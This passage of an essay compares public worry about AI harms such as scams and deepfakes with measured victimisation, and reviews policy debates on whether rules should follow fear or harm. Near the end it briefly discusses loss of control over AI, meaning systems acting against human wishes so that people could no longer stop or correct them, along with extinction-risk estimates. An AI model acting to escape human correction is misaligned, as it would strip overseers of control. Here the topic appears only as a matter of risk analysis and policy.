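| AARP's survey | Victims of fraud | Worry of 6 or more out of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black | 45% | 69% |
| Hispanic | 39% | 61% |
| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 37% | 73% |
| White | 36% | 54% |

Black adults were the most likely to have been victims and among the most worried, much as in the old crime surveys. Asian American and Pacific Islander adults were the exception, because they were the most worried but had been victims about as often as white adults. They make up a small part of the population, so a survey of 1,696 people may have included few of them. AARP did not compare how much money each group lost or how badly the loss affected them.

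### Whether victims worry more

Comparisons between groups cannot show whether the individuals who worry are the ones who have suffered harm. Voce and colleagues, citing a systematic review by Brands and van Doorn (2022), note that researchers have paid less attention to fear of online crime than to fear of traditional crime. Most studies that measure both worry and harm in the same individuals predate the spread of generative AI.

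*Connected and fearful?* (Brands and van Wilsem, 2021) used a representative Dutch panel surveyed in February 2016. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements, such as "I am afraid that someone will break into my computer", on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.88. With age, sex, education, income and device ownership held constant, people who had been hacked in the past year scored 0.57 points higher than people who had not. The difference was 0.28 points for people who had had a computer virus and 0.19 points for victims of online fraud.

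Victims of online fraud worried more than other respondents, but they made up only 3% of the sample, too few to explain much of the difference in fear between large groups. If one group's fraud rate were 6% and another's were 3%, the additional victims would raise the first group's average fear by less than 0.01 points. By comparison, a 70-year-old scored about 0.36 points higher than an otherwise similar 30-year-old, nearly twice the difference associated with fraud. One group can therefore be much more fearful than another without being harmed more often.

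Together, the characteristics that Brands and van Wilsem measured accounted for only 7.5% of the variation in fear. Of the earlier studies they cite on age, one found older people more fearful of online crime, two found them less fearful and one found no difference.

Because respondents reported their fear and recent experiences in the same questionnaire, the study can't show that victimisation caused the fear. Anxious people may notice or remember more incidents. Fear may also lower victimisation by making people more cautious, both online and in the street. In the panel's October answers, each additional point on the fear scale was associated with roughly one-third lower odds of shopping or banking online, but some fearful respondents may already have been avoiding these services.

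Victims' accounts suggest that being scammed changes them. In Gallup's survey, 73% of respondents from scam-hit households said the scam had harmed their mental health or wellbeing. The figure was 65% when the victim was someone else in the household. One woman in her fifties who was deceived by a social media advertisement later found the necklace and earrings she wanted for her daughter on another website but was afraid to buy them. Distress after a scam is different from worry about the next one, however, and Gallup did not report whether victims were more likely than other people to call scams a major threat.

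Other studies suggest that fear of online crime depends on more than experience or likelihood. Maddison and Jeske (2014), in *Fear and Perceived Likelihood of Victimization in Traditional and Cyber Settings*, surveyed 159 people and found that those who thought they were likely to become victims of traditional crime were also more afraid of it, but they suggest that fear of online crime may depend on other factors, such as awareness of one's own vulnerability. Guedes, Martins and Moreira (2025), in *Explaining fear of cybercrime*, surveyed 726 people in Portugal and found that economic insecurity was the main influence on fear of online property crime. People with little money may therefore be more afraid of fraud even if they face the same risk, and reasonably so, since they can least afford the loss.

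The evidence on AI is much thinner. Zhang, Xian and Schuab, in *Experiencing Deceptive AI*, interviewed seven people about deepfake scams. Most had thought of deepfakes as entertainment and had underestimated the danger. During the scams they relied on familiar voices and the social situation and did not check whether the person was real. These accounts suggest that at least some victims of AI-enabled fraud were not especially worried beforehand. But seven people's recollections can't show whether victims in general worried less than others before the fraud or worry more afterwards.

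### Which gaps hold up

The best-supported gap between worry and harm is between older people's concern about scams and how often they have recently lost money to one. Gallup's survey, the FTC's complaint data and the Australian survey were collected in different ways, and none of them suggests that older adults become victims more often than younger ones in a given year. It is reasonable to expect the same of fraud involving AI, but nobody has measured it directly. The gap closes or reverses when harm is measured by dollars lost instead of the share of people who become victims.

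Sexual deepfakes show a similar pattern by sex. Women in Britain fear them more than men do, but the ten-country figures do not show that women are victims more often. This gap between fear and harm shrinks or disappears if the abuse harms female victims more than male ones. For fraud, whether poorer or richer people are victims more often varies by country. The only clear difference by income is that poorer victims suffer greater hardship.

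Some of the largest differences in harm can't be compared with worry, because polls about AI rarely report answers for the groups involved. In Australia, 23.0% of people with a restrictive long-term health condition had suffered online fraud in the past year, compared with 9.6% of others. The rate was 32.2% among First Nations people and 10.5% among everyone else. It was 17.9% among people who mainly spoke a language other than English at home and 11.0% among others. These differences are mostly larger than those by age or income. The problem is worse for chatbots and automated decisions, because there are no reliable rates of harm for any group.

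A better survey would ask each person how much they worry about a particular harm, whether it has happened to them in the past year and how badly it affected them. For fraud involving AI, it would also need a very large sample. At the rates Gallup found, a survey of 10,000 American adults would include about 600 recent scam victims, and only around 70 of them would say that AI was involved.

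## Why worry and harm fall on different people

Nobody has yet run such a survey on AI, so most explanations of why fear and harm fall on different people come from older research on street crime, pollution and online fraud. Several of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a retired man might worry about scams because he could never replace his savings, stay safe by ignoring calls from strangers, and still tell a pollster that scams don't bother him.

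### Vulnerability

People fear harm they could not recover from. Skogan and Maxfield used this idea to explain why women and older people were so afraid of street crime. Physical vulnerability meant being open to attack, unable to resist it and likely to suffer badly from it. An elderly woman in Chicago told one of their interviewers that young thieves had knocked her down to get her purse. She broke her hip, spent more than two months in hospital and still walked with a limp. The same fall would not have seriously injured most 25-year-olds. Social vulnerability meant living close to danger and having little money to repair the damage, which could explain why poorer and Black residents were also more fearful.

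In a statistical model of fear in the three cities, sex and age counted for almost two and a half times as much as race and income. But all four together accounted for only 20% of the variation in fear, and sex and age are crude stand-ins for strength and health, which the surveys didn't measure. Skogan and Maxfield also cite more direct evidence from Riger and Gordon, who found that women who thought of themselves as weak or slow were more afraid of crime than other women. In another study they cite, women who took a self-defence course felt more in control afterwards and worried less.

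Severity and control also seem to matter for online hazards such as fraudulent emails, against which physical strength is no help. Van Schaik, Jeske and colleagues, in *Risk perceptions of cyber-security and precautionary behaviour*, asked 436 British and American students about 16 internet hazards. How risky a hazard seemed depended partly on how severe its consequences were, how much the students dreaded it and how much control they had over it.

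If the same is true of AI, older people and people with little money should worry more about fraud than others who face an equal chance of it. Older Americans do consider the consequences of scams more harmful, and economic insecurity was the main influence on fear of online property crime in Guedes, Martins and Moreira's Portuguese survey. Vulnerability would also help explain why poorer Americans are more likely to expect AI to harm them. It explains American women's greater concern about AI less convincingly, because that concern extends to health care, where nobody has shown that women would find it harder than men to recover from AI's mistakes.

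### Harm missing from the statistics

High fear may also be proportionate to a danger that the statistics miss. Young argued that much violence against women comes from people they know. This violence tends to happen repeatedly, in places where the victim had felt safe, and it cuts her off from other people. Pain thought domestic violence against elderly people was also much more common than most people acknowledged. Smith and Torstensson's Stockholm survey gave little support to this explanation of women's fear. It also found little or no sign that women generalise more than men from one bad experience or place to others.

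In *Women's Fear of Victimization*, Ferraro (1996) offered a related explanation that doesn't depend on uncounted victims. For a woman, a robbery or break-in could turn into a rape, so fear of rape may increase her fear of other crimes. Ferraro tested this in a national telephone survey of 1,101 adults. After he controlled for fear of sexual assault, women were no more afraid of personal crimes than men, and in some comparisons less afraid. The effect on fear of property crime was smaller. One weakness is that he explained one fear by another, and a generally anxious person would score high on both.

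The British survey study *Is the 'Shadow of Sexual Assault' Responsible for Women's Higher Fear* casts doubt on the role of sexual assault in this explanation. The usual method gave the same result as Ferraro's. But when the researchers directly measured which other offences people associated with a burglary, only physical assault increased their fear of burglary. Women may therefore be thinking of violence in general, at least when they think about burglary.

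Official statistics miss much of the abuse that women suffer online. *Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives further results from UN Women's survey of women in public life, in which only a quarter had reported online violence to the police. Nearly 10% of writers and other public communicators said they had been targeted with deepfakes or manipulated images, about twice the rate among journalists. About 24% of all the women said they had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression linked to online violence.

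Australians expected unwanted location tracking to affect them or someone they knew more than any other AI-enabled crime, and this expectation also has some basis in experience. In a survey of 5,304 Australian adults cited by Voce and colleagues, 16% said that someone had electronically tracked them without their consent. Such tracking often occurs in abusive relationships, so victims may be reluctant to report it. However, most of it could be done without AI, and Voce and colleagues suggest that the expectation may reflect a general unease about surveillance.

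Undercounting can explain high fear only if victims know about the harm. A woman who knows her partner is stalking her has reason to be afraid, even though the stalking may never appear in the statistics. But many AI-mediated harms, such as secret fake nudes and automated rejections, are hidden from both victims and researchers. These harms are more likely to make people worry too little than too much.

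### Exposure and precaution

Worried people often avoid whatever worries them, and so give criminals fewer chances. If each risky transaction has a probability *r* of ending in fraud, independent of the others, and a person makes *n* of them in a year, the chance of at least one fraud is:

*p* = 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose older people buy from unfamiliar websites 10 times a year, with a 0.8% chance of fraud each time, and younger people do so 40 times, with a 0.2% chance. In both groups, 7.7% of people would become victims that year. A victimisation survey would show no difference between the groups, although each purchase was four times as likely to end in fraud for the older buyers.

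There is good evidence that fear keeps people away from online services. *Analyzing Persistent Impact of Cybercrime on the Societal Level* combined three representative European surveys from 2012 to 2014. People who had experienced cybercrime thought the risk was higher, and those who thought the risk was higher more often avoided online banking, online shopping and unfamiliar websites. An early loss can therefore make someone fearful and cautious enough that they aren't among the next year's victims.

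Caution can also do harm. A substantial part of cybercrime's cost to society comes from people avoiding online services, according to *Measuring the Influence of Perceived Cybercrime Risk on Online Service Avoidance* (Riek, Böhme and Moore, 2015). Fear may not even make people's computers safer, since Brands and van Wilsem found no sign that fearful people protected theirs better. Women who stay quiet online for safety also lose the chance to be heard. Posetti and colleagues report that 30% of women journalists in 2020 said they censored themselves on social media because of online violence, rising to 45% by 2025. If this silence led to fewer attacks, the lower count would look like an improvement.

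To test whether older people's caution hides a higher underlying risk, researchers can give everyone the same exposure, for example by sending simulated phishing emails to people who don't know they are in an experiment. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* reports that such field experiments have consistently found older people more susceptible.

Laboratory tests have produced conflicting results. In one study, older adults were worse than younger ones at telling phishing emails from safe ones. In another, older adults detected more phishing, and in a third, young adults were more vulnerable to fake websites. In *Phishing suspiciousness in older and younger adults*, older participants seemed more suspicious than younger ones, but the estimate was too imprecise to rely on. The field experiments probably deserve more weight, because people may be more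 alert in a laboratory than when clearing their inbox at home.

In the FTC's complaint data, older Americans report more attempted frauds but fewer losses than younger ones. Perhaps they are good at recognising familiar telephone scams but worse at recognising well-made emails. No one has measured how often criminals try AI-enabled fraud on each age group. Precaution can also do little about some harms from AI. A teenager can't easily stop a classmate from copying a school photograph, and a benefit claimant can't opt out of the agency's software.

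### Fear for others

Some of the gap arises because people worry about harm to others. A mother who fears that someone will use AI to groom her son may be in no danger herself. Comparing adults' worry with adults' victimisation would make her fear look excessive, but the relevant comparison is with the risk to children.

Among Australians aged 25 to 49, about 35% of those with children at home expected someone to use AI to pose as a child and groom a child they knew or target someone else close to them, compared with 27% of those without. Parents were also more likely to think this crime was common, at 45% against 35%. Parents therefore seem to differ from other adults in how they see the world, as well as in having a child to worry about, perhaps because they pay more attention to news and school warnings about such crimes.

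Worry about relatives may also affect comparisons by age. When Australians over 50 said that AI would be used against them or someone they knew, some may have been thinking of a grandchild or a frail parent. Nobody has compared parents' worries about AI with what has happened to their own children. This would be hard to do by asking only parents, since many young victims never tell their parents.

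### Overconfidence

People may worry too little if they believe scams fool only other people. Deepfake experiments partly test this by comparing how well participants think they can spot fakes with how well they do.

Many people overrate their ability to spot deepfakes. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) reviews studies in which untrained people often did little better than chance but tended to be overconfident. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), participants judged two sets of audiovisual deepfakes, and their average confidence exceeded their accuracy on both. More confident people did better on one set but not on the other. Participants rated their confidence only once per set, after they had received feedback and tried again, so the results don't show whether the feedback lowered anyone's confidence.

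Confidence can still be a useful guide to who is more skilled. If everyone overestimated their score by 20 points, the most confident people would still have the highest scores. Several phishing studies reviewed in *It's the deceiver and the receiver* found that people who were more confident in their answers were also more accurate.

The best data by age come from Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*. They asked 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 to judge 20 portraits each, half real and half AI-generated. Average accuracy was 85%, but it fell with each year of age, by 0.61 percentage points among people using phones and 0.23 among those using computers. Between people 40 years apart in age, that amounts to a gap of about 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer. Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points lower than men, but there was no clear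 difference between the sexes below age 50.

Older participants were also less confident, and less confident people did worse. On phones, confidence and experience with AI-generated images together accounted statistically for about a fifth of the decline with age. Kim and Kim asked about confidence after the test, so people may have reported low confidence because they had found it hard. The result therefore doesn't show that raising an older person's confidence would improve their eyesight or judgement.

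These results suggest that older people are right that they find fakes harder to spot, so their worry about AI deception has some basis. Younger people's greater confidence is also partly justified, though it may still be too high. Kim and Kim measured confidence on a five-point scale and accuracy as a percentage, so their results don't show which age group overrates itself most. The participants had also chosen to take an online test that friends shared on social media. The portraits came from models available in July 2025, and newer fakes are probably harder for everyone to spot.

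Participants in these tests knew that any portrait might be fake, but someone who answers a call from a daughter's number has no reason to look for signs of AI. Even a good score is therefore weak protection against a real scam, especially if confidence discourages people from checking. Riek, Böhme and Moore (2014), in *Understanding the Influence of Cybercrime Risk on the E-Service Adoption*, found that confident internet users saw cybercrime as less of a risk and were more likely to bank and shop online. Voce and colleagues cite Australian research in which more confident users were victims more often. Their confidence may have made them careless, or they may just have spent more time online.

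### Media coverage

News reports can make people afraid of crimes they have never experienced. Skogan and Maxfield concluded that crime creates fear mostly indirectly, since few fearful people had recently been victims. Much of what people knew about crime came from friends, neighbours and local talk. Public opinion about new technologies depends heavily on how the media portray them, according to research that Voce and colleagues cite.

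But coverage can create a mismatch between who fears harm and who suffers it only if it reaches some groups more than others or affects them differently. Coverage that frightened everyone equally would only raise the total amount of fear. Warnings to older people about AI scams might have this uneven effect, as might stories about AI and graduate jobs that circulate among students. Nobody has yet linked group differences in worry about AI to what those groups read or watch.

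Coverage can also lead people to worry about the wrong form of a real danger. An older person who has seen several reports about cloned voices may not suspect a fake trading website, even if their overall worry about AI fraud is about right.

### The white male effect

Researchers who study fear of crime usually start by asking why women are so worried, but those who study technology and pollution have found it as useful to ask why some white men are so calm. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) asked 1,512 Americans by telephone to rate 25 health hazards, from nuclear power to suntanning. White women rated every hazard as riskier than white men did. Nonwhite men and women differed significantly on only one, stress. Biological differences between the sexes are unlikely to explain the gap among white people, because they should also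 have produced one among nonwhite people.

Flynn and colleagues then removed the white men with the lowest ratings, one by one, until the average for the remaining white men matched everyone else's. They had to remove 246, or 40% of the white men in the sample. (Later papers give a lower share, 30% in *Gender, race, and perceived risk* and around a third in *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*.) These men were richer, better educated and more conservative than the other respondents. Of these men, 48% trusted government and industry to manage the risks of technology, compared with 31% of the others.

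The removal procedure exaggerates how distinct these men are. Removing the lowest scorers from any group with a low average will eventually bring its average level with the rest, so the result doesn't prove that the remaining white men had no tendency to see less risk. The comparison group also included 124 women and nonwhite men whose ratings were as low as those of some of the 246.

In a survey in "Cancer Alley", a heavily polluted stretch of the Mississippi in Louisiana, women and Black residents also thought environmental risks were more serious. *Gender, race, and perceived environmental risk* attributes the differences mostly to a group of white men who were unusually willing to accept risk. But the effect may not be specific to white men. *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception* cites one study in which Taiwanese-American men also rated risks low, and another in which Asian men's views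 of certain risks resembled white men's.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Flynn and colleagues suggest that white men see less danger because they control more of the technology and benefit more from it. Nonwhite respondents were about 20 percentage points more likely than white ones to report serious environmental health problems where they lived, so some of them may have been describing greater exposure. *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2007) proposes that people accept or dismiss evidence of danger in ways that protect their identity. A man whose standing in his community comes from running a chemical plant, for example, has a motive to doubt that chemicals are dangerous. A person who is calm about a risk may therefore face little of it, or may not want to believe in it.

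For AI, the theory predicts that white men will worry less than everyone else, and that men and women of colour will have similar views. American men are less concerned than women, and Republicans less than Democrats, which fits the theory. But the main polls on AI don't publish results by sex and ethnicity together, so the central prediction is untested. Australian men expect several AI-enabled crimes more than women do, which fits less well. Perhaps the effect applies more to judgements about technology in general than to guesses about whom criminals will target.

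### Men's answers in surveys

Men may fear crime more than they admit. In *Gender, Socially Desirable Responding and the Fear of Crime*, Sutton and Farrall (2005) used a Scottish survey in which 288 people answered questions about their fear of crime and a "lie scale", a set of questions to which the flattering answer is very unlikely to be true. Men who gave more of the flattering answers reported less fear, while women's answers showed no such relation. A statistical adjustment for this tendency suggested that men might be more afraid than women.

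The adjustment estimates what men would say if they cared less about appearances, but it doesn't measure their fear directly. Derksen (2012), in *Gender, social desirability, and fear of crime*, found the same result among 508 residents of Winnipeg but not among 1,009 university students. Women were more afraid of sexual crimes in any case. In an experiment with 40 people, Noon found that women's accounts of their reactions to threatening images matched their physical responses, but men's did not. That is consistent with men hiding their fear or failing to notice it, though the sample was tiny.

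Men may feel pressure to understate their fear, and women to overstate it. When researchers asked people in an English market town to present themselves in the best possible light, men reported less fear than men told to be honest, while women tended to report more than women told to be honest. A survey could therefore exaggerate the difference between the sexes.

No comparable study covers worry about AI. American women were more concerned than men in Quinnipiac's interviews, while Australian men were at least as likely as women to expect AI-enabled crime in an online survey. Men might find it easier to admit worry online than to an interviewer, but the surveys also differed in questions and country. Randomly assigning people to an interviewer or an online form would be a much better test.

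### When fear is a misperception

People who are vulnerable or afraid for others can reasonably worry more than their own chance of victimisation would suggest. Their fear may also be accurate where the statistics leave out harm. Fearful people can also suffer less harm because they take precautions, although someone who gives up online banking after a single virus may be overestimating the danger.

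Overconfident people misjudge danger by worrying too little, while media coverage can make people worry too much or too little. If men understate their fear, the survey results are inaccurate, but both sexes may still judge the danger correctly. The white male effect could reflect bias or a real difference in safety, and we can't tell which from ratings of hazards.

Current evidence suggests that older people's worry about scams is largely reasonable. They tend to lose more money, have less time to earn it back, and in field experiments are more likely to fall for phishing that reaches them. Some younger people probably worry too little, since they lose money about as often as older people do and may overrate their ability to spot a fake. It is still unclear whether women worry too much about AI or men too little, because nobody has measured how much harm from AI each sex suffers overall.

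## Whether rules should follow fear or harm

A government that knows which fears are reasonable must still decide whom to protect first. If it has money for only one anti-fraud campaign, it could aim it at the people who worry most about fraud or at those who suffer most from it. Legal scholars, psychologists and philosophers have argued about such choices for decades, mostly over pollution and radiation.

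*The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001), a review of the psychologist Paul Slovic's work, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's ranking of environmental dangers with that of its own experts in the late 1980s. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites. The experts thought none of these deserved a high level of concern. Indoor radon and indoor air pollution, which the experts rated high, came last with the public. The agency noted, with some unease, that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's list.

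### Following measured harm

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, thought that public alarm was leading the government to protect people from the wrong risks. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), he describes sewage rules designed to save one life every five years. Because the rules encouraged burning the waste, they would also have caused two cancer deaths a year, or ten for every life saved. He also cites workplace benzene rules that cost about $180 million for each life they were expected to save. The same money could have saved many more people elsewhere. Breyer blamed a circle of public fear, congressional politics and scientific uncertainty, and wanted civil servants insulated from politics to make more of the decisions.

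Sunstein reaches a similar conclusion from psychology, arguing that policy should usually respond to "actual risk, not perceived risk". In one of Slovic's studies, people learned how many Americans died in motor accidents each year and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They overestimated dramatic causes such as tornadoes, botulism and murder, and underestimated strokes, asthma and diabetes. Sunstein attributes this partly to the availability heuristic, which is judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. His later book *Laws of Fear* (2005) adds probability neglect, in which people concentrate on the worst case however unlikely it is.

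An agency that based its AI fraud rules on harm rather than fear would start with fake investment schemes. These cost victims far more than calls from cloned voices, although the calls are surely more frightening.

Ranking fraud victims by dollars lost gives a different order from ranking them by hardship, and data cannot settle which ranking is right. A regulator who acted only on good statistics would do a great deal for fraud victims and very little for job applicants rejected by software. The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) points out that official risk assessments often leave out fairness, prevention and people's rights, which leads to disputes about the results. Pollak's *Regulating Risks* (1995), a review of Breyer's book, questions the quantitative risk assessment that is supposed to be the scientific part of the regulatory process.

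Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they disagree about which AI risks are most concerning. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from a list of 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that concerned them most for the period to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of them picked. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%. The experts' concerns also did not always match their ratings of severity. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth among their top concerns but twentieth for severity. This may be partly because they rated severity only in their own fields but could choose any risk as a top concern.

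### Following public judgement

Slovic, whose experiments supplied much of Sunstein's evidence, argued instead that lay people have a "rival rationality" that deserves respect alongside that of experts. They care about how many people a hazard kills, but also about how much they dread it, whether the people at risk agreed to it and whether the danger falls on those who benefit. A climber who falls from a mountain and a child poisoned by a nearby factory each add one to a death count, but most people would want the law to do more about the factory. Similarly, someone might think a fake nude of a schoolgirl is worse than a $500 scam without misjudging how common either is.

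Joe Biden, then a senator, put the argument more bluntly at Breyer's confirmation hearing in 1994, in remarks that Sunstein quotes. Americans knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear power, he said, but they feared reactors more. He called it "incredibly presumptuous and elitist" to suppose that a cost-benefit analysis would change their values.

Sunstein replies that Slovic's own findings show that many popular fears depend on false beliefs. Someone who thinks murder kills more Americans than suicide is mistaken, whereas someone who knows the figures and would still spend more on preventing murders is making a value judgement. Legislators have much more reason to heed the second person, but surveys rarely show whether a respondent's fear reflects values or a factual mistake. Pollsters seldom ask people who call AI a major threat how many people they believe it has harmed.

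Facts and values may also be harder to separate than this suggests. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argue against Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* that people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit and reinforce their view of a good society. They think this explains political conflict over risk, and disagreement among experts, better than simple error does. If so, handing decisions to cost-benefit analysts removes some mistakes from the law, but also the public's values. After Sunstein defended his position, Kahan and Slovic (2006) responded in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing popular fears as faulty reasoning.

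This may apply to the large difference between Democrats and Republicans on AI. If the two parties' voters disagree about how far to trust technology companies, better fraud statistics won't resolve the disagreement. But a legislator who knows that a fear expresses someone's values still has to decide whose values should prevail, and complacency can express values too. A law based on the judgement of the calmest white men in the American pollution surveys would have neglected dangers that fell mainly on other people.

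In a concession to Sunstein, Kahan and colleagues suggest that the best defence of his programme is that cost-benefit analysis keeps the law out of bitter contests over whose way of life it endorses. Kahan's blog post *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005) makes the same point, describing such reasoning as a stealthy way to avoid conflict. Legislators who despise each other's politics might still agree that banks should delay suspicious transfers if they argued only about how much money the delays would save.

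### Counting fear as a harm

Fear is unpleasant whether or not the danger is real, so a policy that reduces it does some good even if it prevents no crime. Adler (2004), in *Fear Assessment*, proposes to include this good in cost-benefit analysis. Regulators already estimate how many days of headaches or coughing a clean-air rule would prevent and give each day a price. Adler would have them do the same for "fear-days", with a standard price taken from interviews about what people would pay to avoid one. The net benefit of a rule would then be roughly:

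*B* = *H* + *vF* − *C*

Here *H* is the value of the other harm prevented, *F* is the number of fear-days prevented, *v* is the price of a fear-day and *C* is the cost of the rule. Suppose a rule on AI voice cloning cost $50 million, prevented $30 million in fraud losses and spared people 10 million fear-days. At $1 a fear-day, the rule's costs would exceed its benefits by $10 million. At $5, its benefits would exceed its costs by $30 million. The result therefore depends heavily on the price, but using one price for everyone at least counts a poor person's day of fear as much as a rich person's.

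The polls on AI mostly measure whether people are concerned, not how often, so they can't be used to count fear-days. If men understate their fear, as some studies of crime suggest, a count would also undervalue rules that reassure men.

A more serious objection is that putting a price on fear rewards people for spreading it. *Probability Neglect*, another of Sunstein's papers, warns that politicians, including public-spirited ones, can exploit people's fixation on the worst case. Under Adler's method, a campaign group could make its preferred rule look more valuable by frightening another million people about voice cloning.

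Adler's approach limits this problem but does not remove it. He wants popular fear to count as one effect among many, so a scare could not by itself justify an expensive rule unless the price of a fear-day was high. He would also count the scare as a harm and compare the rule with cheaper ways to calm people, such as accurate information. But campaigners are not charged for the fear they cause. Reassurance is also risky, since a calmer person may stop checking whether the caller is really their grandson.

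### A say for those most affected

Officials who weigh fear against harm are deciding on other people's behalf. According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic intuition about democracy that people without a say in the decisions that shape their lives are at the mercy of forces they can't control. Fung and Gray apply the principle to people outside a country's borders whose interests are profoundly affected by that country's decisions. AI affects many such people, because a company in California can change a chatbot for users in a hundred countries, most of whom can't vote for the legislators who regulate the company.

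It is hard to know who the affected people are. Suppose a city is deciding whether its police may use face recognition. Somebody may suffer a false arrest because of the software, but only if the city allows it. Who is affected therefore depends on the decision, yet the principle requires the city to identify the affected people before it decides. The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the only consistent solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many questions means nearly everybody. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but objects that the principle then can't show where to draw the line between those who take part and those who don't, which is what its supporters wanted it for.

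Giving everyone an equal vote would also leave those with the most to lose in a minority. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* describes an alternative in which influence is proportional to a person's stake, and presents this as a better fit if the purpose of democracy is to add up interests. Suppose five residents have a stake of 40 units each and 95 have a stake of one unit each. If the two groups vote against each other, the five lose by 95 to five with equal votes but win by 200 to 95 with proportional votes. But somebody has to set the weights, which revives the argument about how to measure harm. The company selling the software also has a large stake, and the principle alone gives no reason to exclude it.

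Statistics can make the principle easier to apply. Nobody could have predicted that Detroit police would arrest Robert Williams, but after the 2019 federal tests a police force could have consulted Black residents in particular. Chatbots and hiring software lack such figures, so it is much harder to find the people to consult.

### Harms that have not happened yet

Comparing worry with victimisation means comparing what people expect to happen with what has already happened. This is reasonable for scams, because next year's frauds will probably resemble this year's. It does not work for loss of control over AI, in which AI systems would act against human wishes and people could no longer stop or correct them. Most Americans are at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Nobody has yet been the victim of such a catastrophe, but that would be true today whether the danger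 were large, small or imaginary. A later survey could not settle the question either, because nobody would survive an extinction to answer it.

Even a danger that people can test repeatedly may leave no victims for a long time. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed the agency's engineers, who estimated the risk at about one in 100 launches. The shuttle had already flown 24 times without such a disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights was about 79% (0.99<sup>24</sup>) if the engineers were right, and almost 100% if the managers' figure was right. The safe record therefore did very little to show which estimate was correct.

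The evidence that mattered before the Challenger launch was data on what cold weather could do to the booster rockets' seals. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the rockets' manufacturer, had that data and argued for hours against launching. With AI, too, evidence about unprecedented dangers has to come from near misses, tests of how systems behave, and an understanding of what might go wrong. The lack of victims doesn't refute fears of such dangers, but it doesn't support them either, because imaginary dangers also have no victims.

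Less extreme fears raise the same problem. Most young Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Payroll records up to 2025 can show whether the losses have started, but not whether the forecast is right.

### Whether present harms should come first

In 2023, a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. This position has considerable merit, because governments can compensate the victims of present harms and check whether a remedy works by counting victims again the following year. The editorial also suggested that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords thought the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated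 and did not want them to distract from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The article itself criticizes wealthy countries for worrying about future suffering while ignoring people in poorer countries who are suffering now.

Price, a philosopher, thinks the *Nature* editorial neglects a basic rule of safety, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. For example, a one-in-10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. We can reasonably learn about shopping fraud by waiting for the first victims, but we couldn't learn that way about a disaster that nobody survived.

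One objection to this reasoning is that it seems to let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Price answers that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of outcomes such as human extinction if AI reached human level. However, these estimates are opinions, and the researchers had no past cases to check them against. Price's rule is also better at showing that a danger deserves attention than at showing how much to spend on it or which precautions would work.

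Sunstein, a leading critic of public fear, rejects the general idea that governments should take precautions against every uncertain risk, but *Laws of Fear* proposes a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious ones. In those cases, he does not rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis alone. Records of harm are a good basis for deciding which scams to tackle first but a poor one for deciding between scams and loss of control, because that choice depends on probabilities the records do not contain.

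### Whether one worry crowds out another

Much of the case for putting present harms first assumes that attention to catastrophe distracts from everything else. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this assumption with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated various dangers.

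The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. The main sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second experiment, where they lowered participants' ratings of the impact of those harms by 0.42 points out of ten. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

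These findings are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They show less about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants saw only a handful of headlines. They also don't cover institutions. A person can rate two dangers nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee that spends a day on one can't spend the same day on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and leaves open whether talk of catastrophe has affected funding, regulation and political agendas.

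Even if present harms had lost attention, it would be hard to establish why. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and the investment then made more people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that warnings could distract policymakers if they concerned only future systems and openly played down current harms.

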